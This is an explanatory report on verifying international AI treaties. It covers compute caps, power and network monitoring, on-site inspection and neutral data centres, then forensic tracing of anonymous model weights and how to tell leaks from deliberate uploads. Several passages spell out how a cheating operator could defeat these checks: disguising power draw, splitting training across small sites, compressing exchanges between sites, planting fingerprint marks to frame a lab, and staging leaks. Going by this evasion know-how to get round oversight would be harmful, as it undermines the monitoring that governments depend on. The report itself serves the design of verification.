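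The same approach works for serving customers, where the verifier feeds logged questions to the declared model and checks whether it gives the logged answers. A cheat might still invent data that make a false record pass the test without doing the work. Researchers have designed further tests against some of these tricks, but Baker and colleagues still list detecting them as an open problem. An operator could also do the declared work but exaggerate how many chips it took, then use the spare ones for something else. Repeating the calculation won't expose this, so the verifier also needs measurements from the site.

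#### Power draw and network traffic

Power meters, temperature sensors and other instruments near the chips could show whether the chips did more work than the logged jobs required. If a job should have kept 5,000 chips busy but 8,000 drew full power, the operator would need to explain the difference. The verifier therefore needs a good estimate of how fast an efficient engineer could have done the declared job, and nobody has a complete method for producing one.

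A verifier might also use these measurements to classify a job without seeing its content. During training, thousands of chips compute in step and exchange large amounts of data, while chips serving customers handle many separate requests. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably difficult to classify jobs from power draw alone when a state is trying to disguise them. An operator could, for example, run dummy calculations to smooth out the power draw. Baker and colleagues find the method useful but too coarse to confirm any of their four claims by itself.

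Network traffic is a stronger test because the verifier can limit it as well as measure it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. To train one model together, the groups would have to keep exchanging corrections to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, one exchange would be 2 terabytes and take about 4.4 hours on a 1-gigabit connection. With one exchange per step, a run of 100,000 steps would take about 50 years. Customers' questions and the model's answers are short texts and would pass through easily. Inspectors could confirm the wiring without reading any code.

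The limit works less well for training that comes after the initial run and uses problems with checkable answers. Much of the computation in this later training goes into generating attempts at the problems, which looks very much like serving customers. Scher and Thiergart focus on the initial run and accept that agreements may have to cover the later stages too.

### The Oxford findings

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rated how well governments could check different kinds of AI agreement. They judged that rules on computation in data centres, including training limits, would not be verifiable if introduced immediately but would be after five years of serious effort. They expected rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain only partly verifiable even then.

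The analysis makes four pessimistic assumptions so that its conclusions hold up under bad conditions. The first is that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. The second is that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computation can achieve. The third is that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and the fourth is that a future treaty may have to cover even that work in detail.

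In their scheme, the operator's equipment produces commitments for everything it computes. The operator then takes the underlying data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. There, software that both sides have approved confirms that the data match the commitments and tests them against the rules, and only the verdict leaves the building. The commitments could come from security features already present in some AI chips or from new devices in the network equipment. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install the network devices within several months of focused work, while new chip features would take years to spread.

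The five-year estimate covers much more than a cap on FLOP. A verifier could check a plain cap partly by looking at how the operator has arranged its hardware, which reveals few secrets. Harack and colleagues discuss such "blunt" controls and cite work by Scher and Thiergart suggesting that the controls could make forbidden runs about a hundred times as expensive. They doubt that hardware arrangements could enforce a complete ban, and the arrangements would also slow legitimate work. Still, two governments that accepted an imperfect check on very large runs might not have to wait five years. They would need political will, without which, Harack and colleagues say, most computation will remain unverifiable.

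### Six layers, or inspectors at the door

Baker and colleagues, writing in the same month, propose combining six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could confirm all four claims by itself, so a cheat who got past one would still face the others.

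The protection these six layers give depends on whether they fail independently. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, a cheat would escape them all less than 2 per cent of the time. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work depend on the same people. A government that entrusts a training run to a small, loyal and closely watched team weakens all three at once, which raises the chance of escape.

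A forbidden training run is harder to keep secret when more people work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 85 of them core contributors. If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the run, the chance of it staying secret would be about 6 per cent with 287 people and 43 per cent with 85. Baker and colleagues expect teams to shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering, though people would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

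MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 (Scher et al.) depends much less on future technology, because inspectors would be on site. Governments would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors, who would examine the code and data before training began. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban would start at 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty.

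These limits are very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would forbid anyone to train a model on that scale again. The limits are this low because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous. A limit meant only to restrain the largest laboratories could be a hundred times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could then ignore small clusters that the MIRI draft requires them to find.

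If inspectors couldn't tell what certain chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often take the place of technology that doesn't exist yet. Such access would be politically difficult, however, because American inspectors would be permanently stationed in Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors in American ones, with the power to stop work.

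### What could defeat the checks

#### Training across many sites

The case that inspectors could find the chips is strongest when 10,000 of them are at one site. A developer could instead split the run among ten sites of 1,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone would find sites of that size. Slow connections between the sites make this harder, but developers can exchange corrections less often and compress them. In the 1-gigabit example, exchanging a hundred times less often and compressing each exchange a hundredfold would cut the transfer time from 50 years to less than two days. Doing so can make training less efficient or the model worse, and whether the method is practical for a cheat depends on the size of those losses.

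Harack and colleagues assume that a cheat can already train a model across scattered sites, and conclude that verification has to include small data centres. Baker and colleagues count all the chips under one owner's control as a single cluster, wherever they are, and point out that chip tracking and whistleblowers still work when the sites are scattered. Scher and colleagues lower the limit for unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. They calculate that a cluster of that size could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years, using a faster 8-bit number format. Seven such clusters working together without loss would need about three and a half months. The draft forbids owners to link clusters in this way, but someone would still have to detect the link. A 10^26 run would take hundreds of these clusters, which would be much harder to organise secretly.

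#### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. A developer could then train it in 289 days on about 370 chips instead of 10,000. A limit that stayed at 10^26 FLOP would still be easy to check, but it would no longer prevent the training of the models governments were worried about.

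Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a given ability forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others catch up. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip manufacturing. Harack and colleagues want agreements to let the threshold change quickly. Scher and colleagues go furthest and would ban research that produces better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

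That last reply creates a harder verification problem than the one it solves. A research idea needs no power station and fits in a few pages. Inspectors under the draft would look for new methods in the approved medium-sized runs, which may reveal some forbidden work. But researchers who kept their results out of those runs would leave very little to find.

#### Inspections that expose secrets

An operator may have to reveal its weights, training methods and customers' data to show that it has kept the limit. A military data centre holds still more sensitive material. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security and consider it the central political difficulty for some agreements. The inspection equipment is also a risk, because a network tap could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage.

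All three proposals try to limit the information that leaves the site. In the Oxford scheme, programs in the neutral data centre report only the verdict. Baker and colleagues would have both sides agree on simple, open designs for the devices, take apart a random sample to look for hidden additions, and keep the devices off the internet. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could read data only under supervision and could not carry any storage device out of the building. Sensitive sites would use more automatic checks and admit fewer foreigners. Scher and colleagues still list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan.

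Declaring where the chips are is less sensitive than logging what they do, although it would give an enemy a list of targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union still told each other where their nuclear bases were. The copies of weights needed for re-running are a more serious concern. If a developer has to deposit them in a shared building, thieves have one more place to steal them from, which matters a great deal to governments that have also promised not to publish weights.

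### Which tools exist

Some tools are ready or nearly ready, mostly those that rely on people and physical access. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and inspections have long been used in regulation and arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear material, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. Inspectors could use similar cameras and seals to show that nobody had removed chips from a data hall or opened a server. Data centres already have security cameras, but a foreign government would not trust them.

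The prototypes are mainly software and chip features that companies developed for other purposes. The most advanced is confidential computing, which lets a chip run an approved program on data that the chip's owner can't see. Companies including NVIDIA, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. A company has also published a limited tool that certifies which code and data produced a model.

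These prototypes have not been tested against a hostile state that owns the chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and its competitor AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Baker and colleagues expect the features in current and next-generation AI chips to be breakable, and manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

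The other methods were still proposals when these reports appeared. In July 2025 engineers still had to design suitable network taps and power sensors, or show that existing products would do. Nobody had built the neutral data centre or the smaller clusters that both sides could trust, and the methods for re-running work still had gaps. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one tamper-resistant device for existing chips could be ready in under two years, or by late 2026 if work began at once. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the related mechanisms inside chips and expected them to take another two to five years. Newer prototypes may have been built since. A government using the tools these reports describe would have to rely mainly on chip records, inspectors and informants to check a training limit.

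## Can anonymous weights be traced to the lab that trained them?

Investigators who find a forbidden model online have to trace it to a lab before they can hold anyone to a release commitment. Researchers have studied this problem mostly because companies sometimes suspect rivals of retraining their models and selling the results as new.

Investigators can examine four things: the model's structure, its weights, any marks that the developer deliberately trained into it, and the text it produces.

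### Structure

A published model normally comes with a configuration file, which describes its architecture, and a tokenizer, which splits text into units and assigns each unit a number. Developers make different choices about both, so an unusual combination narrows the list of possible developers. For example, few laboratories would choose the same numbers of layers and experts as Moonshot did for K3. Reading these files takes seconds, and the investigator only needs descriptions of other models for comparison.

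However, developers often copy each other's designs. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues collected 21 models that share the structure of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama (*Independence Tests for Language Models*, 2025). Only 69 of the 210 possible pairs are related, meaning that one model descends from the other or both have a common ancestor. An investigator who treated shared structure as proof of common origin would be wrong about the other two-thirds.

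### Similar weights

Training starts from random numbers, which leave lasting traces in the finished model. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these traces to identify models. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with weights that don't correspond, even if they learn from the same text. Retraining an existing model preserves much of the original arrangement of its weights.

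Zhu and colleagues built a statistical test on this difference. For two models with the same structure, it works as follows:

1. The program takes one layer from each model. The layer contains thousands of small units, each with its own row of weights.
2. It pairs every unit in the first model with a unit in the second, choosing the pairs so that their rows are as similar as possible overall.
3. If the models are related, the first unit mostly pairs with the first, the second with the second, and so on. If they are unrelated, the pairs come out in random order.
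4. The program calculates how often chance alone would produce such an orderly pairing, and combines the results for all the layers.

For every related pair, the p-value was below 10^-307, about the smallest number the software could represent. When Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.88, consistent with chance. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts and applied four tests at four points during training. One of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about as many as chance predicts.

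Zhu and colleagues' test lets investigators choose the rate of false alarms in advance. If they count only p-values below one in a million as a match, about one unrelated pair in a million will be falsely matched. This guarantee depends on some assumptions about how the developer trained the model. A second version of the test, which compares models with different structures, has no such guarantee, but it behaved in much the same way on the 141 unrelated pairs.

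Investigators don't always need complete copies of both models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file and reduces them to a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes, a set of measurements that stays recognisable after someone retrains the model. The tool compares this with the stored fingerprints of 37 well-known models and reports a probability of descent, but gives no verdict when the probability is between 50 and 90 per cent. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares weight tables directly, which takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

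A match identifies an ancestor model, which may come from a different laboratory than the one investigators are looking for. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu-70B. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed that it descends from Llama 2, but Meta had published Llama 2, so anyone could have downloaded and retrained it. The public learned that Mistral AI had done so because the company's head, Arthur Mensch, acknowledged that the model was theirs.

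### Marks trained into a model

A developer can put a hidden signature in a model by training it to give odd answers to a secret list of questions. An investigator who has the list can ask a suspect model the questions, even through a company's service, and count the matching answers.

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) used 1,024 of these marks and checked 14 public models that did not contain them. Most of these models had much less than a 10 per cent chance of giving a marked answer by accident, and testing about ten marks was enough to separate marked from unmarked models fairly well. Even if an unmarked model gave each marked answer 10 per cent of the time, it would get five or more out of ten right only about once in 600 attempts.

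However, the method requires the developer's help because the investigator needs the secret list. A lab that planned to publish a model and deny it would leave the marks out. Someone who stole the list could also train the same answers into an unrelated model to frame the lab.

*SRAF* (2025) describes a method that does not require marking the model. The researchers searched for prompts that make one family of models give a particular answer because of peculiarities in its weights. Prompts tuned to Llama 2 rarely worked on eight other families. The rate of false matches was almost always below 5 per cent, and was at most 6 per cent on Llama 3.1, a later model from the same company. An investigator needs the weights of the suspected ancestor to tune such prompts.

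### Similar outputs

When a laboratory sells access to a model but keeps the weights private, investigators can still compare the model's answers with those of the anonymous model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send both models the same random fragments of text, record the first token each produces, and calculate how often the two agree. They use fragments with no obvious continuation because any competent model would finish "To be or not to" in the same way.

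The agreement rate means little by itself, because unrelated models also agree some of the time. Nikolić and colleagues therefore run the same test on control models known to be unrelated to the suspect file. They report a match only if the suspected parent agrees with the file significantly more often than every control does. Suppose that, over 1,000 fragments, the parent agrees with the file 60 per cent of the time and the closest control 50 per cent. Chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in a million.

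The test can still go wrong if the controls are badly chosen. General-purpose models are poor controls for two models that specialise in writing code, because any two code models will look unusually similar by comparison. If one of the controls secretly descends from the suspected parent, it will also agree often with the file, and the test will miss a real connection.

The table shows the error rates that these researchers reported.

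| Test | What the investigator needs | Tested on | Related models found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights of both models | 210 pairs | 69 of 69 | Investigator sets the rate |
| Zeng and colleagues | Weights of both models | 150 pairs | 60 of 60 | 0 of 90 |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | The file and stored fingerprints | 120 comparisons | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models | More than 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported matches |

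The weight tests look almost perfect, but the samples are small. If a test makes no mistakes in 107 attempts, its true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 2.8 per cent. At that rate, comparing one file with all 37 models in the database would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one false match. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance would be under 4 per cent. The output test was tried only on models with up to 4 billion weights, about one seven-hundredth as many as K3 has.

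A weights file can also have several parent models, because developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a method that lists possible parents and limits how often the list includes a wrong one.

A model's weights usually remain similar to those of the original model after ordinary further training. Marks trained into a model are less dependable, and one kind almost disappeared in *CTCC* (2025). None of these signals is certain to survive a determined attempt to hide a model's origin.

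### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

Huawei published the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already published. The group set out its evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025).

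The method uses the four tables of weights in each layer that control attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier words when predicting the next one. For each table, it calculates the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights are spread around their average. The values for each type of table form a curve from one layer to the next. The method rescales these curves and measures how closely those of two models match, with 1 meaning that they have exactly the same shape.

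Pangu and Qwen scored between 0.867 and 0.973 on the four tables, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had expanded Qwen into a larger model with a different structure and then trained it further. Alibaba had done something similar with one of its own small models, and the curves had stayed much the same. Yoon's group also found a notice reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's code, as Zhang (2025) reported for the Chinese business site TMTPost.

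Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), a Reuters report. It added that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. This could explain the copyright notice, since a company can reuse code without copying weights.

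The correlation is harder to explain away, but it doesn't prove that Huawei copied the weights. The method reduces a table of millions of weights to one number, and models within Alibaba's Qwen family scored up to about 0.9 with each other. Part of the resemblance may come from how a laboratory trains its models. The two models also use different tokenizers, and Yoon and colleagues could only guess that Huawei had given random starting values to the units that didn't match. A test like Zhu and colleagues' second one, which compares individual units across different structures, would have been more informative.

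The accusers were also hard to assess. Zhang reported that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, but the paper lists six names. The group's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained. The South China Morning Post covered the accusations in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* and disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper.

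According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the calculations. This was an easy case in some ways, because both models were public and their publishers were known. Two governments arguing over an anonymous file would need to have agreed on a test, and on who should run it, before the file appeared.

### Distillation

A laboratory can copy some of a stronger model's abilities without having its weights by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation. The new model starts from its own random weights, so it shares none with the stronger model. Zhu and colleagues count such models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no test that compares weights can detect distillation.

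*TokenPrint* (2026) found little sign that output tests do better, even though the student learns from the teacher's text. It compared the answers of 13 models with those of DeepSeek-V3, which it treats as the teacher of several small models that DeepSeek made by distillation. The two closest distilled models chose the same most likely first token as the teacher 85 per cent of the time. However, two Qwen models outside the distilled series reached 86 per cent, and another distilled model reached only 77 per cent.

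DeepSeek had built these small models by retraining existing Qwen and Llama models, and *TokenPrint* mostly found similarities to those originals. Among 33 candidates, the two closest to the largest distilled model were versions of the Qwen model that DeepSeek had started from. The smallest was slightly more similar to a different Qwen model (0.27) than to its true ancestor (0.26). An investigator could therefore identify a student's starting weights without learning anything about its teacher.

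The origin of Chinese models became the subject of a diplomatic dispute in September 2026. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models "at an industrial scale" since at least late 2024. In their advisory, the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai and said the Chinese government was probably aware, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). They said the companies had sent requests through several routes to gain unauthorised access and had shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Anthropic separately claimed to have disrupted such campaigns by seven laboratories based in China, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

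The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing had made a similar accusation against American companies in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

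Both governments could agree that a laboratory had used distillation and still disagree about whether that was wrong. Customer records could show who had sent a model millions of questions, but American companies hold those records, and Beijing would have little reason to trust them.

A commitment not to release weights would have to define a model's origin in a way that accounts for distillation. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trained a model on Claude's answers and someone published the weights anonymously. The model might write like Claude, and Beijing could argue that an American model had leaked. The simplest rule would assign the model to the laboratory that trained it and treat the source of the training text as a separate question. Under that rule, an American company that kept its weights secret would be in compliance even if some of its model's abilities reached the public through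 someone else's release.

### When there is nothing to compare with

All of these comparisons need a reference, and investigators have none if the laboratory has published no weights and sells no access to its models. In that case, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool would return "no match", which means only that the anonymous file is unrelated to the 37 models in its database.

A successful release commitment would make tracing even harder, because nobody outside the laboratory would have seen the weights of its strongest models. Investigators could still compare the anonymous weights with the laboratory's older or smaller published models, but this would help only if the new model had started from one of them. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot described as an upgraded K3, should match K3 if the company started from K3's weights when training it. If a laboratory starts again from random numbers, comparing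 weights will not link its old and new models.

Tracing anonymous weights would be easier if the lab sold access to the model without publishing its weights. Investigators could then compare the anonymous model's answers with those of the lab's service, unless the lab changed the model behind the service as soon as the anonymous weights appeared. If the lab had used the model only internally, investigators would have to ask for the weights, and they could not be sure that the lab had handed over the right ones.

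### Registering fingerprints in advance

One remedy would be to collect reference fingerprints in advance. Whenever a laboratory finished a model above the threshold, it would run an agreed program to calculate the model's fingerprint and deposit the result in a registry. If an anonymous file appeared later, the registry's staff would calculate its fingerprint and look for a match. Storage would cost almost nothing, since Bin Adil and Aamir's 37 fingerprints fit into 57 megabytes. Those fingerprints also contain no complete set of weights.

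A conventional checksum would reveal less about the model, but it could identify only an exact copy of the file. Altering a single weight changes the checksum completely, so it could not identify a version that someone had trained further.

A fingerprint that survives retraining must contain information about the model. Bin Adil and Aamir's records include the number of layers, their dimensions, and about half a million weights sampled from each type of table. The fingerprints alone were enough to estimate the proportions in which a developer had merged three models. The estimates were 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 per cent, and the developer's published figures were 36, 34 and 30 per cent. A rival with access to a registry could learn a model's structure and perhaps whether it was developed from an earlier one. The dates of the deposits would show how often each laboratory finished a large model.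 An army might not want to admit that a model existed at all.

The two governments could limit what the registry reveals about laboratories' designs in at least two ways. They could keep it in the kind of neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose for checking training, where a program would compare the fingerprints and report only whether they matched. Alternatively, each laboratory could keep its own fingerprints and deposit only a cryptographic commitment, a short string that prevents it from changing them later without detection. It would disclose a fingerprint only if a suspicious file appeared. This protects its designs until the first accusation, but a laboratory that then refused to disclose would look guilty even if it only wanted to keep them secret.

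Neither arrangement ensures that labs make honest deposits. A lab that planned to upload weights and deny it could leave the model out of the registry or submit another model's fingerprint. To prevent this, inspectors would have to confirm that each fingerprint came from the model the lab had trained. They could check against saved copies of the weights, which a training limit would also require, but the release commitment would then need much of the same intrusive access. A registry without inspections would still help trace leaks from labs that registered honestly.

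### How much a match proves

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to combine a test result with what they already know. They take their prior odds that the file descends from a particular laboratory's model and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if the file descends from that model than if it doesn't.

Suppose investigators think there is a 50 per cent chance that a file descends from a model by laboratory A. They run a test that catches every true descendant and wrongly matches 1 per cent of unrelated files. A match is then 100 times more likely if the file is a descendant, so getting one raises the odds from 1:1 to 100:1, a probability of about 99 per cent. The small samples cannot rule out a false-match rate of 2.8 per cent. At that rate, a match would be only about 36 times more likely, and the probability would be about 97 per cent.

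The starting odds matter just as much. If ten laboratories were equally likely to have trained the model, the odds for laboratory A would start at 1:9, and the same match would raise the probability to about 92 per cent. With 50 equally likely laboratories, the probability would be only about 67 per cent. A second test would help, but if both tests measured the same similarity between weights, multiplying the two ratios would count the same evidence twice.

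A negative result can also be useful if the test had a proper reference. If the test catches 90 per cent of true descendants, a failure to match would lower the probability that the model is laboratory A's from 50 to about 9 per cent. But if A has never given anyone a reference, the test will find no match whether or not the model is A's, and the probability will stay at 50 per cent.

Even the 99 per cent figure applies only to which model the weights descend from. Another developer may have retrained a model that laboratory A had already published, as happened with Miqu-70B. If A had not previously allowed the weights to leave the laboratory, the result would be the same whether A, an employee or a thief had uploaded them.

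## Can a leak be told from a deliberate upload?

Once investigators have matched a forbidden file to a laboratory's unpublished model, they still have to find out how it reached the internet. There are six main possibilities:

1. The company's managers published the weights openly, with or without their government's consent (an authorised release).
2. Managers or officials arranged for someone else to post the file (a deniable upload).
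3. An employee or contractor posted it without permission.
4. The company gave the weights to a customer or research partner, and someone there posted them.
5. Criminals or another state's spies stole the weights, and the thieves or a buyer published them.
6. Someone at the company made the file public by mistake.

A company that publishes openly usually says so. The other five cases look much the same to outsiders, who see a file under an unfamiliar name and a company that says it never meant to publish it.

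### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023. Academics, industry researchers and people in government and civil society could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applicants case by case. About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a file-sharing link to the smallest and largest versions on 4chan, an anonymous forum. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub to "save bandwidth".

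Nobody had to trace the model to Meta, which did not deny the leak and said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported. Meta also asked GitHub to remove a user's copy, which it called an unauthorised distribution. It does not seem to have publicly named anyone as the leaker. Analytics India Magazine reported that llamanon had left in the files a unique code meant for tracing leakers, but that Meta had taken no visible action in the first few days. No other report confirms the code.

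Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley doubted that "leak" was the right word, and put it in quotation marks in a US Senate letter (2023) to Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta "should have known" the model would spread, since it had given out complete copies with few protections, and noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, itself. This could mean that the company had welcomed the leak, or that it changed its mind after seeing how popular the leaked model was.

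A user named "Miqu Dev" posted the Miqu model on Hugging Face on about 28 January 2024, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that it expected prompts in the same format as Mistral's models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, some suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, since the company often released models without fanfare. Others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

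By 31 January, when Slashdot reported the leak, Arthur Mensch had blamed it on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said the file was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had made for a few selected customers. He did not ask Hugging Face to remove it, but left a comment there suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Outsiders had only his word that a customer's employee was responsible, although they had little reason to doubt it.

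Both companies acknowledged within days that the models were theirs, and doing so broke no treaty. Under a release commitment, the same admission could put a government in breach, so companies might be slower to make it.

### What thieves and insiders took in 2025 and 2026

A search of news reports from 2025 and 2026 found no theft or leak of a major developer's unreleased weights. This is only weak evidence that none happened, because the search covered 2025 thinly and ended in October 2026, and companies don't always notice or announce thefts. The reported incidents involved code, documents and access to models.

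The closest case was an attack on Mistral in May 2026. A criminal group called TeamPCP hid password-stealing software in TanStack, a popular collection of free programming tools, and used it to get into a Mistral developer's device. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that the group offered about 450 code repositories for $25,000 and threatened to publish them if they didn't sell within a week. Mistral confirmed the breach but said that its core code, customer data and research systems were safe. The stolen files came to about 5 gigabytes, roughly 1/300 the size of Kimi K3's weights, so they can't have included a large model. The same software also reached the systems of two OpenAI employees, which had access to a limited set of the company's code, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026).

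Four months later someone offered Mistral code for sale again. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that Mistral denied a second breach and that the code looked much like what had leaked in May. Files dated after May would have pointed to a new theft. Investigators could apply the same test to leaked weights, because a model finished in August cannot have been stolen in May.

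Other incidents began with people who had legitimate access, or with mistakes:

- In March 2026 a default setting at Anthropic made uploaded files public and exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts about an unannounced model, as The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported.
- In April a small group used that model, Claude Mythos Preview, without permission. They got in through a person who was authorised to work with Anthropic's models under a third party's contract, according to the Russian news site The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели*. Anthropic said it had found no sign that anyone had broken into its own systems.
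- In January a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages on the company's AI chips and software for the benefit of China. He took them in 2022 and 2023, and prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).
- In October a court kept a former OpenAI engineer in custody on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors cited his "ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. He has not been convicted.

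These cases make it easier to believe a laboratory that denies breaking its release commitment. If accused of deliberately uploading a model, it could point to criminals who publish what they cannot sell, to a contractor who shared his access, or to a wrong setting. The six possibilities also overlap, as Ding was both an insider and, according to the jury, an economic spy. If someone like him had posted a model online, investigators might have identified the employee in a few weeks but needed years to establish who he was working for.

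### What would separate the explanations

Access logs are the most useful evidence. A company's storage system can record which accounts opened the weights, when, and how much data left the network. A theft might show up as a strange login followed by a large transfer, and an insider leak as a transfer from an employee's own account. If a customer leaked the file, the developer's logs would show only the original delivery. A deliberate upload that the company planned to deny might show up as a routine copy approved by a manager, or as a gap in the records.

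The version of the model that appears online also helps narrow down who uploaded it. A developer usually has many versions: copies saved during training, the finished weights in full, and compressed copies for customers. The uploaded Miqu files were compressed. In replies to Mensch's comment on the Hugging Face page *Might consider attribution*, users begged Mistral for the full version, and one concluded that the uploader probably didn't have it. A compressed upload fits Mensch's account, because Mistral had given its customers a compressed version. If the full weights had appeared, an ordinary customer would have been a much less likely source.

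Developers can give each recipient a slightly different copy. Ten yes-or-no marks are enough to distinguish 1,024 recipients, though a developer would want more in case retraining removed some. The marks identify which copy leaked, but investigators would still have to find out whether the recipient posted it or a thief stole it. The developer also has every marked copy, so it could stage a leak by uploading one with a customer's marks.

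A company's reaction is weaker evidence. Meta sent takedown notices and Mistral did not, which is some evidence that Mistral wanted its model to spread. But the file was a compressed copy of an old model, and Mensch may have decided that chasing it wasn't worth the bad publicity. Takedown notices are also easy to send, and a company that had staged a leak would have good reason to send them. A reaction that could hurt the company's business, such as cancelling a valuable customer's contract or letting outsiders read its logs, is stronger evidence of a real leak.

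The company under suspicion holds most of this evidence. Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had chosen them, what safeguards it had used and what it had done to track the copies. Outsiders could not answer any of these questions. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The two senators were at least writing to a company in their own country. Beijing would be in a worse position if it had the same questions for Meta, as would Washington if it had them for Moonshot.

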